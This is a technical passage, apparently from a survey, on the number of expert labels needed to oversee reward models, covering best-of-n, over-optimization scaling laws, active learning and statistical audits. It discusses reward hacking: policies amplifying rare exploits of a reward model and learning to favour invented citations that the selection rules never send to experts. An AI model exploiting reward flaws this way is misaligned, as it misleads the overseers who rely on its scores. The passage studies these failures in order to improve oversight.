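Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset, and its theorists describe the same problem with a coverage coefficient. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it for a prompt $x$ as

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $\pi^*$ is the better policy that the developer wants to match. If the two are identical, $C$ is 1. If $\pi^*$ spreads its probability evenly over the best 1/64 of the original responses, $C$ is 64. For best-of-n itself, when no two responses have the same score, $C$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about 32 at $n = 64$.

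Huang and colleagues write $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ for the reward model's mean squared error on the original responses. For any selection method and any $C$ from 16 up to the largest value the original policy allows, they construct a problem on which the method's expected reward is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}$ below that of $\pi^*$. For a linear head with $d$ effective features, the squared error after $N$ random labels is roughly $d/N$. With constants set to 1, coming within $\Delta$ of $\pi^*$'s expected reward then takes about $Cd/\Delta^2$ labels. For the earlier effective dimension of 154 and $\Delta = 0.1$, that is about 15,000 labels if the policy does not change and about 490,000 if $C$ is 32.

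Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot, in general, reach the best possible expected reward, whatever the choice of $n$. Sriraman and Block prove that a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but they count wins in comparisons rather than measuring expected reward. When a developer counts wins, a losing response that recommends a fatal dose counts the same as a losing response that is slightly wordy. Expected reward is therefore the better measure for expert oversight, which is mainly concerned with rare and severe failures.

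Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. As $n$ grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

Coverage matters even when the scores are exact, because best-of-n can only return responses that the original policy produces. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. The same limit applies to harmful responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit of the reward model depends on the exploit's probability under the original policy and the number of draws.

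Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Under a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies a response's original probability by up to $e^{(r-\bar r)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\bar r$ is the average score. For an overrated response that scores 5 points above the average, this factor can reach 148 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.5$.

Developers often track how far the policy has moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to original probability over the new policy's responses. This average can stay small even when a rare exploit becomes common. If an exploit grows from 0.01% of responses to 10%, and all other responses keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is only about 0.6 nats. Best-of-4 sampling has about the same divergence, but it can at most quadruple the probability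 of any response.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a constructed example in which the divergence levels off until the sampler finds the highest-scoring outcome, at about 10,000 draws. A small and stable divergence is therefore weak evidence that the expert labels still cover what the policy does.

### Measured over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the experts. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the labels trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. With $d$ now standing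 for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at $n = 100$, the whole gain is gone at about 5 million samples.

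With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Above that threshold, more data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimization. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, while four times as much data improved it substantially, so the information in the labels limited the gold reward.

Training without a reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation.

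Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If every response suits every prompt, the average gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is at most

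$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy cannot reliably do better than the best of those. The best of 40,000 normal draws averages at most about $4.6\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of 400,000 at most about $5.1\sigma$, so ten times as many labels raise the limit by only about 10%. The formula also suggests stopping optimization when the KL divergence reaches roughly $\log M$, or about 10 nats for 20,000 labels.

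Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from one fixed policy. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two logarithmic forms, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better in the noise-free tests with larger proxies.

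As in the UltraFeedback test, such slow growth makes savings factors look large. A selection method that raises the peak reward by about 10% at 20,000 labels would appear to cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 10. The theorem also leaves out adaptive label collection and assumes that the reward of each response is independent of the others. A real policy can learn from one labelled response how to write a better one, so fresh labels could improve on the bound.

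### Labels for a policy that keeps moving

The usual remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate its value by splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final reward is higher by

$$\beta\, d\log k.$$

The first extra round raises the reward most, and each doubling of the number of rounds $k$ adds the same amount. If every round needs as many fresh labels as the first, the number of labels grows in proportion to $k$ while the reward grows only with $\log k$. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

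Labelling the responses that the optimised policy actually gives avoids the factor $n$. If best-of-64 multiplies the probability of a fault by nearly 64, one label on a returned response can be worth up to 64 labels on original ones. In the earlier example, experts had to check several hundred responses to find a fault that occurred in 0.2% of them, since nothing marked it in advance. If the reward model gives the faulty responses its highest scores, best-of-64 returns one 12% of the time, and an expert finds the fault after checking about eight responses. Faults that the reward model scores like ordinary responses stay as rare as before, so labelling returned responses does not make them easier to find.

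A corrected reward model will in turn favour different responses, so the target keeps moving. A standard argument about learning under drift shows what this costs. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the probability of any set of responses can change between one label and the next. Suppose the developer uses the latest $m$ labels, all free of noise, to train a reward model with $d$ effective features. The labels are on average about $m/2$ steps old, so the error on current responses is at most about

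$$\frac{d}{m} + \frac{m\Delta}{2}.$$

A larger $m$ shrinks the first term but includes older labels. The best choice is $m = \sqrt{2d/\Delta}$, which gives an error of $\sqrt{2d\Delta}$. To keep the error at $\varepsilon$, the policy can move by at most $\varepsilon^2/(2d)$ per label. If it moves steadily until none of its responses overlap with the original ones, the experts must provide about $2d/\varepsilon^2$ labels in that time.

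The table compares label counts for $d = 154$ and an error of 10%, with noise-free labels and constants set to 1.

| Situation | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| Policy stays fixed | 1,540 |
| Best-of-64, labels on original responses | about 99,000 |
| Best-of-64, labels on the returned responses | 1,540 |
| Policy drifts until its responses are entirely new | about 31,000 |

The third row assumes that the reward model used for selection stays the same while the experts label its choices. The last row can be pessimistic, because the experts' judgements don't change, so old labels stay correct. A network that generalises well may rank the new responses correctly even if none of them are labelled.

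With a noise floor of 0.2, the same calculation gives about 104,000 labels for the drifting policy under passive learning and about 21,000 under active learning. Active learning still reduces the number of labels by a factor of $1/\nu$, which is 5 here, as long as it reaches its best rate within each window of labels.

The drift bound requires the policy to change slowly, but online guarantees based on the eluder dimension do not. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of examples in which each example can still surprise a learner who has seen the earlier ones. Suppose experts report exact rewards and the learner requests a reward only if two reward functions that fit all earlier answers differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the current response. Each request then concerns an example that the earlier answers did not settle, so the number of requests cannot exceed the eluder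 dimension, however the policy changes.

When preference labels are noisy, more of them are needed to resolve each surprise. For a linear reward with $d$ features, the guarantee requires about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, with constants and logarithms set to 1, compared with $d/\varepsilon^2$ on a fixed distribution. With 154 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 2.4 million labels instead of 15,400. Das and colleagues' bound for APO has the same dependence on $d$ and $\varepsilon$. For networks the guarantee is practically useless, since even a single ReLU unit with 20 inputs has an eluder dimension of at least 9.8 million. The bound covers the case where a policy finds every separate error in turn, but an actual policy may find only a few.

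### Fresh labels and chosen pairs at Google DeepMind

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest label savings for a policy that changes during training. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. They simulated the raters with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator computed a reward for each of two responses and sampled a preference from the Bradley-Terry model. The team used the same simulator to measure the final policies' win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 unseen prompts.

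They compared four procedures, each of which requests one preference label per prompt in batches of 64:

- **Offline:** the starting policy writes all the responses. After collecting the labels, the developer trains a reward model and then the policy.
- **Periodic:** every 400 batches, the developer trains a new reward model on all labels so far and then a new policy, which writes the next responses.
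- **Online:** the reward model and the policy change after every batch. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them chosen at random.
- **Information-directed:** this is online training with a different choice of pair. The reward model has 100 extra small networks that estimate its uncertainty, and the algorithm selects the pair on which their predicted preferences vary most.

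The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report this as a more than tenfold gain in label efficiency, and they put the gains in earlier work at twofold to fivefold on narrower sets of prompts.

This tenfold gain does not measure how much active learning saves, because the offline baseline also uses responses from a different source. The proper baseline would be a passive learner that labels random pairs from the current policy, and the online procedure is close to that. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four procedures and write that the three alternatives did much better than offline training. They give a numerical factor only for the information-directed one, so their stated results do not show how much of the gain comes from fresh responses and how much from choosing pairs.

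The periodic procedure can't help with this split at 20,000 labels because it first updates the policy after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Until then, it collects labels only on the starting policy's responses.

The online procedure also contains an improvement unrelated to labels. Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. Without it, they had to lower the learning rate or go back to an earlier policy, and both reduced performance. Part of the advantage over offline training may therefore come from more stable training.

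Their examples suggest that the pair selection helps by avoiding near-duplicate answers. For a question about a comment's sentiment, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." An expert learns nothing about the policy's accuracy by comparing two versions of the same answer. If a random sample contains many such pairs, a simple filter for near-duplicates might achieve some of the same saving.

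The algorithm chose which responses to compare, but it used every prompt in order of arrival. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work. In expert review, the developer must also decide which prompts need an expert, and the experiment provides no evidence about that decision.

The simulated raters were also easier to learn from than real experts. They shared one reward function, followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and never missed a fault because of fatigue. Their answers were still noisy, and their reward model was much larger than the one being trained. This made the test more realistic than one with perfectly consistent labels. But the simulator also did the final scoring, so the test had the same loophole as the ActiveDPO experiments.

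Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of 1,000 at a million labels, which comes from extrapolating a fitted curve. They model the win rate after $n$ labels as

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for the information-directed and offline procedures. For two such curves, the ratio of labels needed for the same win rate grows as a power of $n$. Going from a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure. The projection also relies on the offline win rate at a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts.

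The projection is very different if the reward gain of both methods grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, and the information-directed procedure always gains 11% more. The savings factor is again 10 at 20,000 labels, but only about 25 at a million. Their law describes a fixed policy and may not hold for online training, so this projection is no more reliable than the first. The measured tenfold savings are much stronger evidence than either projection.

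No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The prompts come from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. An earlier study from the same line of work found that choosing uncertain pairs improves a reward model when the policy stays fixed.

### Choosing labels during reinforcement learning

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose which prompts to label while the policy trains. Their labels are correct answers to mathematics problems, so the training signal is whether a response reaches the right answer. For unlabelled problems, they use the policy's most frequent answer as the label.

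With substitute labels alone, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The labels' accuracy had been falling before the collapse, because the policy was training on its own mistakes and then repeating them more often. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training became stable.

An expert's answer is most useful when it changes the training signal most. Suppose the policy writes eight responses, five with the same wrong answer and three with the right one. The substitute label rewards the five and penalises the three, while the correct label does the opposite. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the two normalised signals, which is 5.7 in this case. If all eight responses are wrong, the correct label rewards none of them, and the distance is 2.8. Expert labels are therefore most useful on problems that the policy usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

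Computing this score requires the correct answer, so their method, CARE, predicts the score from features of the responses, such as the distribution of answers and the response lengths. It trains on substitute labels that it predicts to be reliable, sends the problems with the highest predicted scores for labelling, and drops the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with three sizes of the Qwen3 model and a budget covering 20% of the problems.

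| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Substitute labels only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% correct labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% correct labels, most varied answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% correct labels, CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling the problems with the most varied answers, a common form of uncertainty sampling, did about as well as labelling random problems. Both methods did about as well as using no correct labels, because they kept the wrong substitute labels for the other 80% of problems. Both improved when the researchers trained only on the labelled problems, so a large part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding bad substitute labels. Selection helped too, since choosing randomly among the unreliable problems, instead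 of by predicted score, lowered performance.

On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the labels. This 2.5-fold reduction is relative to labelling everything, so it doesn't measure how many labels CARE saves over random selection.

These labels also reduce the new labeling needed as the policy changes. A correct answer can be used to grade every later response to the same problem, while a preference label covers only the two responses the expert compared. Labels can be reused this way when experts can write down a correct answer or a precise criterion and a program can reliably check responses against it. For a treatment plan or a long proof, the expert may have to judge each new response herself.

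## Cheap labels on everything and expert labels on a selection

In the theorems so far, an example has either an expert's label or no label. In practice, a language model or a lay annotator can cheaply label every example, and experts then label only some of them. How much expert time this saves depends on where the cheap labels are wrong and whether those places can be identified before an expert looks.

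### Why the earlier bounds don't apply directly

Developers combine the two kinds of label in several ways. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose language model labels all the data and a reward model learns from those labels. People then label the cases that the language model probably got wrong, judging by the reward model's scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also uses human labels as examples. For each new pair, the system retrieves similar pairs that people have labelled and shows them to a group of language models. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a stronger language model as the expert and pass it the reward model's uncertain cases.

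The lower bound of $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ came from two cases that only expert answers could tell apart. Cheap labels that favour the same answer as the experts would distinguish the cases without any expert answers. But the learner doesn't know in advance whether they do, and in the worst case the cheap labels are random. So no algorithm can guarantee that it will need fewer expert labels with every cheap labeller, and any saving depends on an assumption about the particular labeller used.

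The baseline also changes, because in a fair comparison the passive learner gets the same cheap labels plus expert labels on random examples. Otherwise, any savings from the cheap labels would be counted as savings from selection.

### Predicting where the cheap labeller errs

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, use the example of medical images that a resident labels cheaply and a physician labels expensively. They measure error against the physician and count only the physician's labels. They show that the obvious method, which trains a second classifier to predict where the two labellers differ and asks the physician only about those images, can fail even with unlimited labels. If the second classifier misses the resident's errors on 3% of images, those images enter the training data with wrong labels, and more labels collected this way don't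 remove them.

Their algorithm controls the misses. It works in rounds, each with half the target error of the last:

1. Find the examples on which the surviving functions still disagree. The rest need no label, as in CAL.
2. Ask both labellers about a random sample of the disputed examples. Train a difference classifier that misses very few of the weak labeller's errors and, subject to that, flags as few examples as possible.
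3. Draw a larger sample. Ask the expert about the flagged examples in dispute and the weak labeller about the others.
4. Retrain on all these labels and start the next round.

Let $D$ be the share of examples in dispute and $F$ the share that are both disputed and flagged. Let $d$ and $d'$ be the VC dimensions of the main class and of the class of difference classifiers. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of expert labels in the last round is at most

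$$\frac{d\,(2\nu+\varepsilon)(F+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{d'D}{\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is the number of labels needed to train the reward model, and the second is the number needed to learn where the labellers differ. The table uses a noise floor of 0.2, an excess error of 0.01, $D = 0.8$ and $d' = d$, with constants set to 1. The last column compares each total with the first term alone when the expert labels every disputed example.

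| Disputed examples flagged | Training labels | Labels for the difference classifier | Reduction in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $3{,}320\,d$ | $80\,d$ | none |
| Half | $1{,}680\,d$ | $80\,d$ | 1.9 |
| One in ten | $370\,d$ | $80\,d$ | 7.4 |
| None | $41\,d$ | $80\,d$ | 27 |

For these values, $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ is $400\,d$. The last row is lower, which is possible because the cheap labels carry information that a learner with only expert labels lacks. Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound for the whole run sums the rounds more loosely and is always at least of order $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$. Hanneke's 2025 algorithm achieves that order with expert labels alone.

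If the weak labeller's errors follow no pattern, the top row applies. For example, if it is wrong on a random 20% of pairs, a difference classifier that misses almost none of these errors has to flag nearly every pair, so the expert labels as many pairs as before. Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their algorithm does poorly against random errors. They also say that no algorithm can save labels when the weak labeller always gives the opposite of the expert's answer. This seems too pessimistic, since a learner that noticed the pattern could reverse every answer.

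Preference labels have the same problem even when the weak labeller is excellent. Under the theorem, the weak labeller errs whenever its label differs from the expert's, even if the difference comes from the expert's own inconsistency. If 16% of experts give the minority answer on each pair, a weak labeller that always gives the majority answer will still disagree with the expert 16% of the time. These disagreements are random, so the difference classifier has to flag nearly every pair. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's worked example, by contrast, the expert always gives the same input the same label.

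Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, do without the difference classifier. They score each candidate function $h$ on the cheap labels of all disputed examples, then correct the score with expert labels on a random part of them. For an example with expert label $y$ and cheap label $y_W$, the estimated loss is

$$\mathbb 1[h \neq y_W] + w\,\big(\mathbb 1[h\neq y] - \mathbb 1[h \neq y_W]\big),$$

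where $w$ is one divided by the chance of asking the expert, or zero if nobody asked her. The correction vanishes whenever the two labels agree. If the cheap labeller is wrong on 10% of the disputed examples, the algorithm can therefore ask the expert about a tenth as often at the same accuracy, without knowing which tenth is wrong. With experts who dissent 16% of the time, the reduction is at most about sixfold, before counting the labels that it takes to measure the cheap labeller's quality.

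The method works best when the cheap labeller's error rate varies little across the disputed examples. If the cheap labels are poor, the algorithm stops using them, and the expected number of expert labels stays of the same order as without them. Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on distorted images of handwritten digits, using the dataset's true labels as the expert labels. When the cheap labels came from networks trained on other kinds of distortion, the method needed about 40% as many expert labels as passive learning and 56% as many as active learning without cheap labels.

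### Correcting an average

Many oversight questions ask for one number, such as how often experts prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. Suppose a judge model scores all $N$ pairs and experts label a random $n$ of them. Write $\bar Y_n$ for the average expert label, and $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ for the judge's average score on the labelled pairs and on all pairs. The corrected estimate is

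$$\bar Y_n - \lambda\,(\bar f_n - \bar f_N).$$

If the labelled pairs happen to be ones that the judge scores unusually high, the second term pulls the estimate down. The variance per label is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$ when $N$ is very large. The best weight is $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, which leaves $\mathrm{Var}(Y)(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. The number of expert labels for a given precision therefore falls by a factor of at most

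$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this is about 2.8. When both labellers choose between two answers and each answer is equally common, $\rho$ equals $2A-1$, where $A$ is the rate at which they agree.

| Judge agrees with the expert | Correlation $\rho$ | Largest savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25 |

A limited pool lowers these factors because the judge's average over the whole pool is then uncertain too. The formula in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a factor of 2.4 instead of 2.8 when experts label a tenth of all pairs.

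Expert disagreement also limits the factor. If two experts agree on a share $A$ of pairs and the answers are evenly balanced overall, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed $2A-1$ for any judge, so the factor cannot exceed $1/(2-2A)$. At 73% agreement the limit is 1.9, even for a judge that predicts exactly how the experts split on every pair.

The gains measured on human judgements are smaller still. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) used this correction to estimate win rates between language models. The correction saved up to 12.2% of the human labels with an existing judge and up to 24.8% with one fine-tuned on earlier human labels. These savings reduce the labels needed by factors of 1.14 and 1.33, which correspond to correlations of only 0.35 and 0.5. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), automatic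 metrics gave factors between 1.03 and 1.16.

However, a poor judge does little harm, because $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero when the judge's scores are uninformative. In the *PPI++* (2023) experiments, the tuned estimate was essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone. The developer must estimate $\lambda$ from the same expert labels, which makes the estimate somewhat less precise when there are few of them. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the conditions under which the tuned estimate is still better than using the expert labels alone.

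### Choosing responses by expected error

Choosing responses for expert labeling at random wastes effort on those that the judge almost certainly scores correctly. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) give each response $x$ its own chance $\pi(x)$ of going to an expert. They start with the judge's score for every response and, for those an expert labels, add the expert's correction divided by $\pi(x)$. The resulting estimate is unbiased as long as every response has some chance of going to an expert. Its variance is lowest when $\pi(x)$ is proportional to $e(x)$, the typical size of the judge's error on responses like $x$ (the square root of the expected squared error).

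For a large pool, the number of labels needed is then proportional to $(\mathbb E[e])^2$, compared with $\mathbb E[e^2]$ under random selection. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary responses and 36% of difficult ones, and one response in ten is difficult. Then $e$ is 0.1 for ordinary responses and 0.6 for difficult ones, so $\mathbb E[e^2]$ is 0.045 and $(\mathbb E[e])^2$ is 0.0225. Choosing items by $e$ halves the number of labels, and 40% of them go to the difficult tenth. If half of all responses are acceptable, random labeling without a judge would take 11 times as many expert labels as this method. The judge's scores account for a factor of 5.6 and the choice of items for a factor of 2. Choosing items can raise the total saving above $1/(1-\rho^2)$, but only if the judge's errors are concentrated and the developer knows roughly where.

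Zrnic and Candès found a similar division on real data. When they estimated public approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a survey, their method needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain random sample, and about 25% fewer than random labels combined with the same predictions. For a regression of income on age in census data, it needed over 60% fewer labels than random labels combined with predictions.

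Wrong estimates of $e$ can make selection worse than random sampling. If a judge is certain but wrong about a response, the rule may give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Usually no expert sees such a response, and the final estimate looks precise but is off. When an expert does see one, her correction is weighted 1,000 times and the final estimate jumps. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) trained a predictor on little data, and its poor uncertainty scores made active sampling less accurate than random sampling.

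The remedy is to select some responses at random. If half of the expert labels go to randomly chosen responses, every response is at least half as likely to be labeled as under purely random sampling, so the variance from the judge's errors is at most twice as large. Li, Zrnic and Candès use estimated errors to choose the mixture. In large samples, their estimate is never worse than with either rule alone, provided the error estimates are good enough to find the best mixture.

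Estimating an average is much easier than training a reward model. With 400 random expert labels, a developer can estimate an approval rate to within about 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the experts' reasons are. Those labels cannot determine the 4,096 weights of a linear head. She can correct an average using only the judge's average error, but to correct a reward model she needs to know which pairs the judge gets wrong. Zrnic and Candès' theorem extends to logistic regression, and so to a Bradley-Terry head on frozen features. But their best selection rule is designed for one chosen coefficient at a time, and the theorem requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover training a deep network.

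### Experiments with machine and expert preferences

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar et al., 2026) combines cheap and expert labels on mathematics and physics problems. The model being trained writes eight responses to each problem. The response with the most common final answer is labelled preferred, and the one with the rarest is labelled rejected. In each of four rounds, an oracle checks 300 of these pairs and reverses the wrong ones.

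Some of the 300 are pairs in which even the most common answer was rare. In the others, most responses agreed, but the problem is far from those the oracle has already confirmed, as measured in the network's hidden features. The model trains directly on its own labels for the remaining high-agreement pairs. It also writes and labels new problems modelled on ones it solved correctly.

The table gives accuracy after four rounds (1,200 oracle labels). The four baselines select pairs in other ways and train only on the oracle's labels.

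| Model and test | Before training | Random selection | Best of four baselines | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

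Xu, Parmar and colleagues write that CoAct beats the best baseline by 4 to 8 points at the end, but their table shows margins of 0.3 to 4.8 points, with only two of the six above 4. Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from the oracle's labels. On GSM8K with Llama3-8B, the oracle's labels alone raised accuracy from 23.5% to 36.4%, and self-labelled pairs and new problems added about 7 points. But CoAct's lead over the other methods depends on these additions, because without them it fell below the best baseline on all three tests with this model.

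No person labelled anything in these runs; the oracle was GPT-5 with access to the reference answers. Accuracy was similar when GPT-5 judged without them, which Xu, Parmar and colleagues take as evidence that strong models can replace human annotators. That may be true for problems with a checkable final answer, but it doesn't carry over to judgements on which experts and models differ.

They also prove that machine labels add information. In their bound, $N$ machine labels with error rate $q$ count as $N(1-2q)^2$ clean ones, so 10,000 labels with 20% errors count as 3,600. The proof assumes that the errors are random. If they were systematic, the model would learn them.

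*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses human annotators and studies which comparisons should go to them and which to a language model. Its dataset, MultiPref, has both a human and a machine label for about 10,000 comparisons. Miranda and colleagues train a predictor that estimates how good a reward model would be if trained on any given mixture of human and machine labels, then choose the mixture with the best prediction. The resulting reward models did better than ones trained on only human or only machine labels. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex intentions.

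Training this predictor takes human labels on many comparisons, so the method saves human labels overall only if it transfers to new data. Simulations on three other datasets suggest that it does. The result also shows that more human labels don't always make a better reward model, perhaps because machine labels are more consistent. The benchmark used to train the predictor matters for oversight. If it doesn't test for a certain kind of harm, the predictor isn't trained to send comparisons involving that harm to human labelers.

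*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats how to divide a labeling budget as a statistical problem. It models preference labels as more expensive and more informative than machine labels, but less so than exact expert answers, and derives a sampling rule for a fixed budget.

### Errors that never reach an expert

Oversight fails most seriously when the cheap labeller is wrong and the selection rule doesn't flag the error. Suppose a judge model compares 10,000 pairs of responses and has low confidence on 1,000 of them. In 180 of the other 9,000, it prefers a response because of an impressive citation that doesn't exist. The developer sends the 1,000 low-confidence pairs to experts and trains a reward model on all 10,000 labels, including the 180 based on fake citations.

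None of the 180 pairs reaches an expert. The reward model learns to favour invented citations, and because it agrees with the judge about them, its uncertainty on those pairs is also low. The experts' labels don't reveal the problem, because the process corrects every mistake the experts see. Collecting more expert labels on uncertain pairs wouldn't help.

A random audit of the confident pairs can find the wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the pairs are wrong, the chance that $m$ random labels include at least one wrong pair is $1-(1-q)^m$. Here $q$ is 2%, so 150 labels give a 95% chance of finding one. For other values of $q$, a 95% chance takes about $3/q$ labels.

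| Share of confident labels that are wrong | Random labels for a 95% chance of finding one | Expert hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10,000 |

If experts check 150 randomly chosen confident labels and find no errors, then with 95% confidence at most 2% of the confident labels are wrong. The second step of Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm includes this kind of audit. It asks both labellers about randomly chosen disputed examples, regardless of how plausible the cheap labels look.

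These counts assume that the expert recognises every bad pair she sees and never flags a good one. Suppose her label is wrong on 5% of pairs for reasons unrelated to the fault. She then disagrees with the judge on 5% of pairs if the judge has no fault, and on 6.8% if it has one. Telling these rates apart takes about 1,000 labels for an 80% chance of detection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If she also writes down why she disagrees, a single note that the citation doesn't exist reveals the fault, and 150 labels are again enough. If she doesn't check citations, no number of labels will reveal the fault.

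A second judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed to find an error if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose it disagrees with the first judge on all of the bad pairs and on another 3% of the confident pairs. Two in five disagreements are then real errors, so an expert who labels six of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. CoAct's distance rule works on the same principle. In the final round on GSM8K with Llama3-8B, 83% of the high-agreement pairs it picked were wrong. But two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, and then they agree on the bad pairs. Only random selection finds errors at a rate that doesn't depend on what the models have in common.

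Policy training can make a rare fault common, so a developer who spreads her audit over the training run is more likely to catch it than one who does the whole audit at the start. By the time she catches it, however, the policy has already learned the fault.

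## Label savings measured in experiments with deep models

No theorem so far predicts the savings factor for a deep network that a developer would actually train, so developers have to rely on experiments. Researchers usually take a labeled dataset and hide the labels. They reveal the labels of a small random sample, called the seed set, and train the network on it. A selection rule then picks a batch of further examples, and the researchers reveal those labels and train the network again. After several rounds, they plot accuracy against the number of labels and compare this learning curve with the curve for randomly chosen examples.

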